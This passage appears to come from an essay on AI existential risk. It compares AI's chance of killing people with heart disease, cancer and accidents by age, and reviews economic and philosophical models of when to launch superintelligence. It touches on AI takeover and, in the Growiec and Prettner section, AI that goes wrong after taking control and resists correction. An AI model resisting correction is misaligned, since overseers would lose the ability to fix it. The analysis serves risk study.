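Hodgeson made a bolder comparison in *AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*, an essay published by AE Studio in September 2022. He wrote that heart disease and cancer caused about 20% of American deaths in 2020, and that car crashes caused slightly more than 1%. He then wrote that if a global catastrophe happened by 2100, the odds that AGI caused it would be about 30%, far higher than the odds from conventional risks.

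But the 30% is AI's share of catastrophes, not the chance that AI causes one. To get that chance, we have to multiply by the probability of a catastrophe:

chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 = chance of any catastrophe by 2100 × 30%

If there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and AI accounts for 30% of that risk, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%. A person's own risk of dying in one is lower if some people survive. Comparing the 30% directly with the share of all deaths caused by heart disease would be like saying that sharks are more dangerous than heart disease because they cause a large share of deaths from animal attacks at sea.

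The figure for heart disease and cancer is also about half what it should be. The two diseases caused 42% of American deaths in 2024, according to the counts in CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* and CDC's provisional total for that year. They still caused about 38% in 2020, when COVID-19 raised total deaths. Each disease alone causes roughly 20% of deaths, so Hodgeson may have used the figure for one disease as the figure for both.

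With the right share, his comparison would fail even if a catastrophe by 2100 were certain and killed everybody, because a 30% chance that AI caused it would still be lower than the 42% for heart disease and cancer together.

In his footnotes, Hodgeson cites a more useful estimate from the philosopher William MacAskill, of about a 3% chance, apparently over 50 years, that misaligned AGI ends our lives or takes away our autonomy. A 20-year-old American has roughly a 4% chance of dying of heart disease by 70, and a slightly higher chance of dying of cancer. So MacAskill's figure would put the risk of dying from AI a little below that of either disease, even if losing autonomy always meant death.

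A 3% risk of death from AI would still be about 4.5 times the risk of dying on the road, which is 0.67% over 50 years at the 2023 US rate. Hodgeson says AGI is 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as likely to kill the reader as an erratic driver, depending on whose estimate they believe. A hundredfold difference would require a 67% risk from AI, which some of the pessimists he cites would accept. A thousandfold difference is impossible unless erratic drivers cause only a small fraction of road deaths.

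### Break-even probabilities by age

A better comparison starts with a person's age and a fixed period. The *break-even probability* is the chance of death from AI that would equal the chance of death from the most likely other cause for a person of that age over that period.

In Arias and colleagues' life table, 96,428 of every 100,000 newborns would reach 40 and 95,760 would reach 43, so a 40-year-old has a 0.69% chance of dying within three years. Heart disease causes about 12% of deaths between 35 and 44, which makes its part of the risk about 0.08%. For longer periods, we do the same for each age band and add up the results:

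chance of dying of a disease = sum over age bands of (chance of dying in that band × the disease's share of deaths in that band)

The table below combines the life table with CDC's counts of deaths by cause and approximate population figures for each age band. The last column shows the cause of death that AI would have to match.

| Age | Period | Heart disease | Cancer | All causes | Break-even probability for AI |
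|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 years | 0.006% | 0.01% | 0.23% | 0.09% (accidents) |
| 20 | 30 years | 0.6% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 1.5% (accidents) |
| 20 | Whole life | 23% | 20% | 100% | 19% (heart disease) |
| 40 | 3 years | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.69% | 0.2% (accidents) |
| 40 | 30 years | 4.0% | 4.4% | 19% | 4% (cancer) |
| 40 | Whole life | 23% | 21% | 100% | 19% (heart disease) |
| 60 | 3 years | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.8% (cancer) |
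| 60 | 30 years | 17% | 15% | 71% | 14% (heart disease) |
| 60 | Whole life | 24% | 20% | 100% | 19% (heart disease) |
| 80 | 3 years | 3.5% | 3% | 15% | 3.4% (heart disease) |
| 80 | 30 years or whole life | 24% | 20% | 100% | 19% (heart disease) |

The figures for deaths from all causes are reliable for 2024, but those for single diseases are rough because CDC's counts group everyone over 65 together. Cancer causes a larger share of deaths at 67 than at 90, so the cancer figures are probably too high for the oldest people and a little too low for a 40-year-old over the next 30 years.

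The lifetime break-even probability is lower than the chance of dying of heart disease because anyone AI kills can no longer die of heart disease. If *h* is the chance of dying of heart disease in a world without AI deaths, and *a* is the chance that AI kills the person first, the two risks are equal when:

*a* = *h* × (1 − *a*), so *a* = *h* ÷ (1 + *h*) = 0.23 ÷ 1.23 = 19%

The National Safety Council gives lower lifetime odds, 1 in 6 for heart disease and 1 in 7 for cancer, which would put the break-even probability at one in seven. According to ABC17 News, the council approximates lifetime odds by dividing one-year odds by life expectancy. That shortcut works for a danger that is the same at every age, but heart disease mostly kills people older than the average American. If we used it for all causes together, the lifetime chance of dying would be only 71%. The 19% is probably more accurate,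 though one in six is a fair round number for the lifetime threshold.

The break-even probability for a 20-year-old is about 200 times higher over a lifetime than over the next three years. Young people rarely die, so even a small risk from AI can be their largest in the short run. One commenter on the 2022 calculation made this argument about American students, whose yearly chance of suicide he put at about 1 in 6,000. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, spread evenly over the years, and a 10% chance of killing any given person, it adds a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 460. Even if the first year's risk were a tenth of that, it would still be higher than the risk of suicide.

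The thresholds also differ between people of the same age. A 20-year-old American man is 2.7 times as likely to die within a year as a woman of 20, so AI would become her main risk at a lower probability. Smoking greatly increases the chance of dying from heart attacks, lung cancer and several other diseases, according to the National Cancer Institute, so smokers have a higher threshold.

Death rates also fell in every age group from 2024 to 2025, and the overall age-adjusted rate fell 4.6%, according to provisional CDC figures. The short-term thresholds in the table are therefore slightly too high for someone reading it now.

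Tejada-Vera, Bastian and Curtin (2025) also warn in *Deaths* that any ranking depends partly on how the list divides causes of death. The CDC counts all cancers together, but lung cancer would come sixth if ranked separately. Car crashes, which the CDC counts under accidents, would come 13th. Splitting up heart disease and cancer would make it easier for AI to come first without making AI any more dangerous. The table uses the broad categories because those are what most people mean by "cancer" and "heart disease".

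### Testing Christiano's claim

We can test Christiano's remark about the people in the room by starting with his September estimate of a 15% chance of losing control of AI within three years. Multiplying that chance by the share of people a takeover would kill gives the average person's risk of dying from one. We can then work out how large that share must be for AI to be the leading cause of death over those three years.

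| Age | Share killed for AI to be the leading cause | Share killed for AI to exceed all other causes combined |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 60 | 5% | 18% |
| 80 | 23% | 85% |

If a takeover killed a tenth of people on average, AI would be the leading cause of death over the next three years for people aged 20, 40 and 60, but not for those aged 80. If it killed half, as Christiano's 2023 estimates roughly imply, AI would be the leading cause at all four ages, and people aged 20, 40 and 60 would be more likely to die from it than from all other causes combined.

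If a takeover killed half of people, AI would still be the most likely cause of death for a 40-year-old by 2029 even if Christiano's 15% estimate were 30 times too high. The chance of a takeover within three years would have to be only about 0.4% for AI to be the leading risk for a 40-year-old, and 1.6% for a 60-year-old.

But taken literally, his remark about the room covers how people will eventually die, not only deaths within three years. Most of the audience will live long enough for heart disease and cancer to become serious risks. For the remark to be true, the chance of dying because of AI would have to exceed about 19%, so a 15% chance of takeover isn't enough, even if a takeover killed everyone.

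The literal claim is true only if some of the risk comes after the first three years. The table shows what happens if the third-year risk of about 6% continues.

| Chance of a takeover | How the total could arise | Share killed for AI to be the leading lifetime cause |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Three years of risk, then none | Impossible |
| 25% | The third-year risk continues to year five | 75% |
| 37% | The third-year risk continues to year eight | 50% |
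| 50% | The coin flip, if developers take the fastest path | 37% |

Christiano hopes the chance of a takeover is well below 50%. If it were 30%, a takeover would have to kill more than 60% of people on average. His 2023 estimates fall short of the lifetime threshold, since they gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover. Deaths in smaller AI accidents would also count towards his claim, but they would have to be very common to make up the difference.

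The timing matters even more for an 80-year-old. The average American of that age has 9.4 years left, so many would die of something else before a takeover in the late 2030s. The literal claim is therefore most plausible for younger members of the audience, who would face the danger for longer.

Christiano's remark is true for most adults if he meant the next few years and his September estimate is even roughly right. Over a whole lifetime, it is true only if the chance of takeover is considerably higher than 15% and a takeover would kill a large share of humanity.

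### The same test with survey medians

Survey medians are much lower than Christiano's estimates. To compare them with the thresholds, we assume that the risk is the same every year until the forecast's deadline. In the table, we also assume that everyone dies in the outcome AI researchers were asked about, although that outcome included permanent disempowerment. We assume that disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity kill 30% on average.

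| Median forecast | Chance of death over 3 years | Chance of death over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Tournament's AI experts: 3% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Tournament's AI experts: 12% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of people by 2100 | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.015% | 0.15% |
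| Superforecasters: 2.1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of people by 2100 | 0.02% | 0.24% |

By the researchers' and experts' median estimates, AI would be a 20-year-old's leading risk of death over the next three years, slightly ahead of accidents. Over 30 years, it would be about level with accidents or a little behind. For a 40-year-old, AI would rank second to accidents over three years, ahead of heart disease and cancer, but well behind both diseases over 30 years. A 60-year-old would be far more likely to die of either disease than of AI over any of these periods.

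Even based on the superforecasters' median forecasts, AI is more likely than heart disease or cancer to kill a 20-year-old within three years, mainly because those diseases kill so few people in their early twenties. Accidents would still be several times as likely as AI to kill a 20-year-old in that period.

These short-term results depend on spreading the risk evenly over time. Someone who expects powerful AI only after 2050 should put the risk for the next three years much lower, while someone who expects it by 2030 should put it higher. The lifetime result doesn't depend on this assumption. Every median is below 19%, so on these forecasts the literal version of Christiano's claim is false at every age, even if every disaster they cover killed everyone.

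The AI researchers' mean answer, 16.2%, is closer to the lifetime threshold but still below it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about extinction alone, so it is also each person's risk of dying that way. A 40-year-old American has a 2.8% chance of dying of anything else in ten years, and a 60-year-old has a 12% chance. If Hubinger is right, AI is by far the greatest danger to the 40-year-old over the next decade and about as dangerous to the 60-year-old as everything else combined. Over their whole lives, though, a 10% risk would still leave both more likely to die of heart disease, unless the danger from AI continued beyond the decade.

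## Counting the lives technology saves against the risk it adds

A comparison between AI and cancer is incomplete if AI might also cure cancer. A technology can be the most likely thing to kill somebody and still lengthen their life on average. Suppose AI has a one-in-four chance of killing a 40-year-old soon, and otherwise doubles the 40 years they have left:

expected years left = 3/4 × 80 = 60

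AI is then more likely than heart disease to kill this person, yet they can expect to live 20 years longer than they would without AI. So even if Christiano is right about what will probably kill his audience, they wouldn't necessarily live longer without AI.

People who have tried to count both sides reach very different answers. They disagree mainly about how much life technology could add and about whether people who don't exist yet should count.

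### Faster science against engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), economist Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of faster science against one danger, viruses that people design to be deadlier than anything in nature. He first drafted the report in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumes that science will at some point make such viruses much easier to produce, starting a "time of perils" in which everyone has an extra yearly chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. Speeding up science by a year brings its benefits forward but also starts the time of perils a year earlier.

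In the simplest version, a parent can delay the danger by pausing science for a year. The pause spares the child one year of extra risk. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so the risk costs two lives, or 2*d*. But the pause also deprives the grandchild of a year's scientific progress, which would have made their life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life. The two sides are equal when:

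2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, so *d* = 0.19%

The income figure comes from an estimate that a year of science raises everyone's income by 0.25%. Clancy values a year of healthy life as much as a 1% rise in income for 200 people, so a 0.25% rise is worth 0.125% of a year of life to each person. For health, he credits science with 56% of the annual gain in world life expectancy, which was 0.34 years.

The full model adds up the effects on everyone, now and later, and allows for delays. Clancy estimates that research takes about 20 years to produce new technology, which then takes another 54 to reach the average person. A virus could spread within weeks, so the danger arrives decades before the benefits. He also gives distant benefits less weight, because he thinks there is a 2% chance each year that something like transformative AI will make past trends useless as a guide. With these changes, the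 break-even value of *d* is 0.1545%, or about 1,500 micromorts a year. In his preferred version it is 0.12%.

To estimate the real danger, Clancy used the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts forecast how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of people within five years.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
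| Median forecast, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Median forecast, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Median forecast, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Clancy's estimate of the extra yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra deaths a year, at today's population | 170,000 | 3.1 million |
| Extra yearly chance of extinction | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |

Some forecasters may have given a low figure for 2100 because they expected AI to transform the world before then. Clancy therefore raised the forecasts to estimate the risk in a world without that transformation. He fitted yearly probabilities to the forecasts for all three dates, with a jump when the dangerous period starts, around 2037 or 2038. Finally, he multiplied these probabilities by the share of people killed, which he assumed would average 2% for pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of people, and 20% for larger ones that leave survivors.

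If the experts' forecasts are right, engineered pandemics would kill about as many people each year as all accidents do now. That is a quarter of the break-even level, and the superforecasters' figure is less than one-seventieth of it. Clancy also compares the average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The science dollar does 331 times as much good if there is no added danger, 326 times as much on the superforecasters' numbers and 239 times as much on the experts'.

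This supports Wildavsky's view that progress makes people safer overall, at least for disasters that leave most people alive. But a fourfold margin over the experts' forecast isn't very reassuring, because only 14 experts contributed and the average death tolls are assumptions.

### How extinction can reverse the result

The break-even value of 0.1545% leaves out the possibility that a pandemic ends civilisation. Extinction would cost every later life as well, and here the forecasters disagree far more. Clancy calculates that the experts' yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. (Dividing the rounded figures in the table gives 114.)

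The result then depends on how much the long-run future is worth. If it is worth 100 years of the present world's welfare, one extra year of danger has an expected cost, on the experts' forecasts, of:

0.0228% × 100 years = 0.0228 years, or about eight days of everyone's present welfare

In one version of the model, faster science is a bad idea if the future is worth more than 100 years. With the superforecasters' estimates, the future would have to be worth about 14,000 years to produce the same expected loss.

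A hundred years is a low threshold for anyone who gives future people equal weight, because humanity could last far longer. Such a person should oppose faster science if they trust the experts, and perhaps even if they trust the superforecasters. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's short-term results can't show which group is right.

Caring about future people can also favor technology. If the parent in the simple example cares about great-grandchildren too, the break-even danger rises from 0.19% to 0.26%, because more generations benefit. Later generations strengthen the case for science, unless science might prevent them from existing, in which case they weaken it.

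Clancy's results don't apply to AI, which he left out because its progress comes more from company laboratories than from the academic institutions he was studying. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. That is about 0.04% a year, nearly twice the biosecurity experts' figure for engineered viruses. AI could also bring much larger benefits than an ordinary year of science.

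### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which some writers have used. About 170,000 people already die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

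He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let *m*0 be a person's yearly chance of death without it and *m*1 their yearly chance after a successful launch. If the chance is the same every year, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. Let *q*0 and *q*1 be the quality of life before and after, and let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Then:

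expected value without a launch = *q*0 ÷ *m*0

expected value with a launch = (1 − *x*) × *q*1 ÷ *m*1

The launch is better for the average person when the second amount is larger, which means:

*x* < 1 − (*q*0 × *m*1) ÷ (*q*1 × *m*0)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of people who keep a 20-year-old's death rate. If the quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk of catastrophe is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success adds only 20 years, it is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, it rises to 67%.

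Many readers found 97% absurd, and several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful. Changing one assumption at a time, with the same formula, gives:

| Assumption | Break-even probability of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Every survivor can expect 1,400 years | 97% |
| Medicine has a 50% chance of achieving the same without superintelligence | 49% |
| Future years count for less, at 3% a year | 44% |
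| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| A successful launch has only a 1% chance of bringing the 1,400 years | 25% |

The 44% shows how much the argument depends on the very distant future. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts only about a twentieth as much as a year now. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less the more they already have. His usual setting for this, taken from health economics, lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

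The threshold stays high under each of these changes, so the argument doesn't require immortality to be likely. It does assume that the only options are to launch immediately or never, and it counts only the lives of people alive today.

### How long to wait

Most people who want to delay superintelligence hope to make it safer first. Bostrom's second model therefore assumes that the risk of a disastrous launch falls each year at a rate *r*. Waiting reduces that risk, but people keep dying of ordinary causes while they wait.

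We can find the best moment by comparing the two effects over a short delay. If *p* is the current risk of a disastrous launch, waiting prevents *r* × *p* of the loss. People also live through the delay itself, which is worth *m*1 when we measure it as a share of a 1,400-year life. Against this, a fraction *m*0 of people die who would otherwise have had a 1 − *p* chance of that long life. The best time to launch is when:

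*r* × *p* + *m*1 = *m*0 × (1 − *p*)

*p* = (*m*0 − *m*1) ÷ (*m*0 + *r*)

With 40 years of life expectancy, *m*0 is 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year (a continuous rate *r* of about 0.105), the best time to launch is when it reaches 19%. The wait in years is ln(starting risk / 19%) / *r*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
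|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when progress is moderate or the starting risk is very high, because a short wait is enough if progress is quick, and waiting achieves almost nothing if progress is very slow.

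The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant 2.5% annual chance of death gives the right life expectancy but puts many deaths too early, because most people die old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.76% of the world's population a year. People alive now will be older by the time of a launch, so their death rate might be higher, say 1.1%. At that rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 9%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from nine years to 16.

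Fewer people would also die during a delay if ordinary mortality fell without superintelligence. If treatments for ageing cut the 2.5% death rate by 90%, the target risk drops from 19% to less than 2%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% lengthens to 32 years. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that such treatments were coming within five years. But he thinks near-superintelligent AI is more likely to raise death rates at first, because new medicines need long trials and the AI could, for example, help people make weapons.

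His later models let the rate of safety progress vary. Researchers might learn fastest just after they have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the real thing, and more slowly once they have solved the easier problems. A pause of months or a few years at that point would then be worth more than the same pause earlier, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent, and says the models alone don't support any particular policy.

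### Old against young

The best time to launch differs between people. An 80-year-old American has about nine years left and a 20-year-old about 60. If success would give each of them 20 more years, an immediate launch raises the older person's life expectancy if the risk is below 69%, but the younger person's only if it is below 25%.

Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as many governments do, would favour an earlier launch, because old and sick people have the least to lose and can't wait for a safer one. He rejects the opposite view, that people who have reached about 70 have already had a full life, because old age would be much less of a burden if medicine could restore health.

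Some people who replied to the paper online thought it described the interests of someone old or ill with no family. Bostrom answered that old people care about their grandchildren, but young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel. That seems too quick, because many grandparents would refuse even a small chance of their grandchildren dying in exchange for a longer life, while fewer grandchildren would want their grandparents to accept such a trade.

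The same critics complained that the paper gives no probability for life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays, but said it had been slow so far. The table of thresholds suggests that the missing probability matters a lot, since a 50% chance of life extension without superintelligence cuts the threshold from 97% to 49%.

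### Existing people against future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström accepts that superintelligence could extend life enormously but still thinks the argument is reckless. He is 58, so he might well benefit from an early launch. He first objects that Bostrom's paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that extinction is uniquely bad because of the vast number of possible future lives, and Häggström was shocked to see Bostrom leave those lives out.

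Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and ignore most of their preferences. He suggests that an average person would think it mad to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Some people want humanity to continue whether or not they live to see it. The paper also doesn't mention consent. He thinks it would be reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk.

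Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he was exploring one moral view and wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He still thought this view was closer to how governments behave than one that counts all possible future people equally, since governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. This is probably true, but a government can care less about future people than about current citizens and still care whether there are any future people.

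Another critic pointed out that the simple model does not distinguish between a 97% chance that everybody dies and a certainty that 97% of people die while the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising and that he never called it acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a risky technology.

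Even a little concern for future people delays the best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for existing people alone is after nine years, when the risk is 19%, and it gives them an average of 910 more years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a 6% risk.

Now suppose we care only about humanity's survival. Individual deaths no longer count as a cost of waiting, but other existential risks do. Binder proposed a model of this kind in 2021, which Bostrom cites. By Ord's estimates, the risk from everything except AI is about one in 15 per century, or 0.07% a year, and the best time to launch is when:

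*p* = 0.07% ÷ (0.07% + 10.5%) = about 0.7%

Reaching that level takes about 41 years, and in Bostrom's model 64% of the people alive today would die in the meantime. The same starting risk and rate of progress therefore lead to a launch at a risk of either 19% or 0.7%, depending on whose lives count. Better forecasts of AI risk wouldn't remove the disagreement about when to launch.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

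The economist Charles Jones argued in *Life and Growth* (2016) that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but staying alive does not. A society that keeps growing will therefore want to put more of its effort into safety, even if that slows growth. Clancy lists evidence that rich countries have been doing this for decades. Health's share of both spending and research has risen, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

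Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and set the value of a year of life at 6 on a scale where a 1% rise in consumption adds 0.01. Then in the first year:

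gain from growth = 0.10

expected loss from extinction = 1% × 6 = 0.06

The planner uses the AI at first, but the value of a year of life rises by 0.1 each year as people get richer, and reaches 10 after 40 years. The expected loss then equals the gain, so the planner stops using the AI. By that point the planner has accepted a total extinction risk of 33%.

The answer is very different if each doubling of consumption adds only half as much value as the one before. The planner then stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. A year of life is worth 6 at the start and can't be worth more than 7, however rich people become. So even unlimited wealth would justify a single gamble only if the chance of extinction were at most one in seven. Nobody can observe how much people would value consumption 50 times today's level, so we can't choose between these answers from data alone.

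Longer life is a stronger reason to accept risk than extra wealth, because a second healthy century might be nearly as good as the first, while a second car adds less than the first. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly once AI also reduces mortality. Much of the gap between Bostrom's high risk thresholds and the economists' lower ones comes from whether the reward is more years or more money.

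In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing AI risk. US agencies typically value preventing one death at over $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth over $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. He found that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk was usually best, even without counting future generations. People could accept this conclusion whether they wanted an early launch or a late one.

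### Ongoing and one-off risk

Faster growth can reduce danger if it shortens the period when people are at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with Philip Trammell. Humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it. Suppose this dangerous period would last 100 years with a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, and that faster growth would halve its length but raise the yearly risk to 0.3%:

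total risk at the slower rate = 1 − 0.998^100 = 18%

total risk at the faster rate = 1 − 0.997^50 = 14%

In this case, faster growth is safer overall, even though it makes each year more dangerous. Faster growth would be worse if it more than doubled the yearly risk, or if greater wealth never led to greater safety.

The argument also assumes that the danger is a state risk, which builds up over time. If the danger comes from step risks instead, one for each dangerous invention, faster growth brings the same risks sooner and doesn't reduce the total. It can even increase the total, because people have less time to prepare for each invention. Superintelligence probably involves both kinds of risk. A race towards it leaves less time to make the launch safe, but a successful launch might end several ongoing dangers at once.

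It might also leave a new one. In their work on p(doom), Growiec and Prettner consider AI that shares human goals when it takes control but later goes wrong and resists correction. They divide the path to disaster into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that people can't correct it if they go wrong later. If each is 50%:

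chance of disaster = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 19%

A third of that comes from AI that initially seemed safe. Bostrom's simple model leaves this possibility out, since everyone who survives the launch can expect 1,400 years. We can add it as an extra yearly risk after the launch:

| Yearly risk of extinction after a successful launch | Life expectancy | Break-even risk of the launch itself |
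|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% |
| 1% | 93 years | 57% |
| 2.5% | 39 years | None, since life expectancy falls |

So a small remaining danger hardly affects the argument for existing people, but a yearly risk of a few per cent would destroy it.

Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious than Bostrom. They find that a planner acting for humanity, who values both consumption and human survival, might forgo transformative AI altogether if the extinction risk could not be reduced to zero. This result holds under what they consider realistic risk aversion, and reverses only if the value of extra consumption has no upper limit. Even then, the planner would still give up a great deal to lower the risk.

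### Individual death and extinction in one model

For a completely selfish person, it makes no difference whether they die alone or with everybody else. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show what changes when people care about their descendants. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of an ordinary death and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person who values future benefits only if they survive to enjoy them gives a benefit *t* years away a weight of:

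((1 − *m*) × (1 − *M*))^*t*

Someone who cares equally about later members of their family still gains if their descendants receive the benefit. If births exactly replace deaths, ordinary mortality drops out and the weight is:

(1 − *M*)^*t*

With *m* at 2.5% and *M* at 0.1%, a selfish person gives a benefit 50 years away 27% of the weight of one today, while the family-minded person gives it 95%. If *M* rises to 1%, the weights fall to 17% and 61%. The family-minded person gives future benefits more weight because children can carry on after a parent's death, but extinction would kill the children too.

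In this model, *M* matters even to someone who ignores it as a cause of their own death, because it reduces the value of everything they do for later generations. This effect also explains why two people can draw opposite conclusions about AI from the same death rates. A selfish person in poor health loses little by gambling on AI, since their *m* is already high. A person who cares mainly about their family's future has much less reason to accept a higher *M* in exchange for a lower *m*.

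Growiec and Prettner call their result a paradox because a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. The exception they allow is that people may still invest in a measure they believe will work. This exception probably covers many of the important cases. If there is a 10% risk of extinction within the next five years, preventing it benefits people almost immediately, so even a selfish and impatient person has good reason to pay for it.
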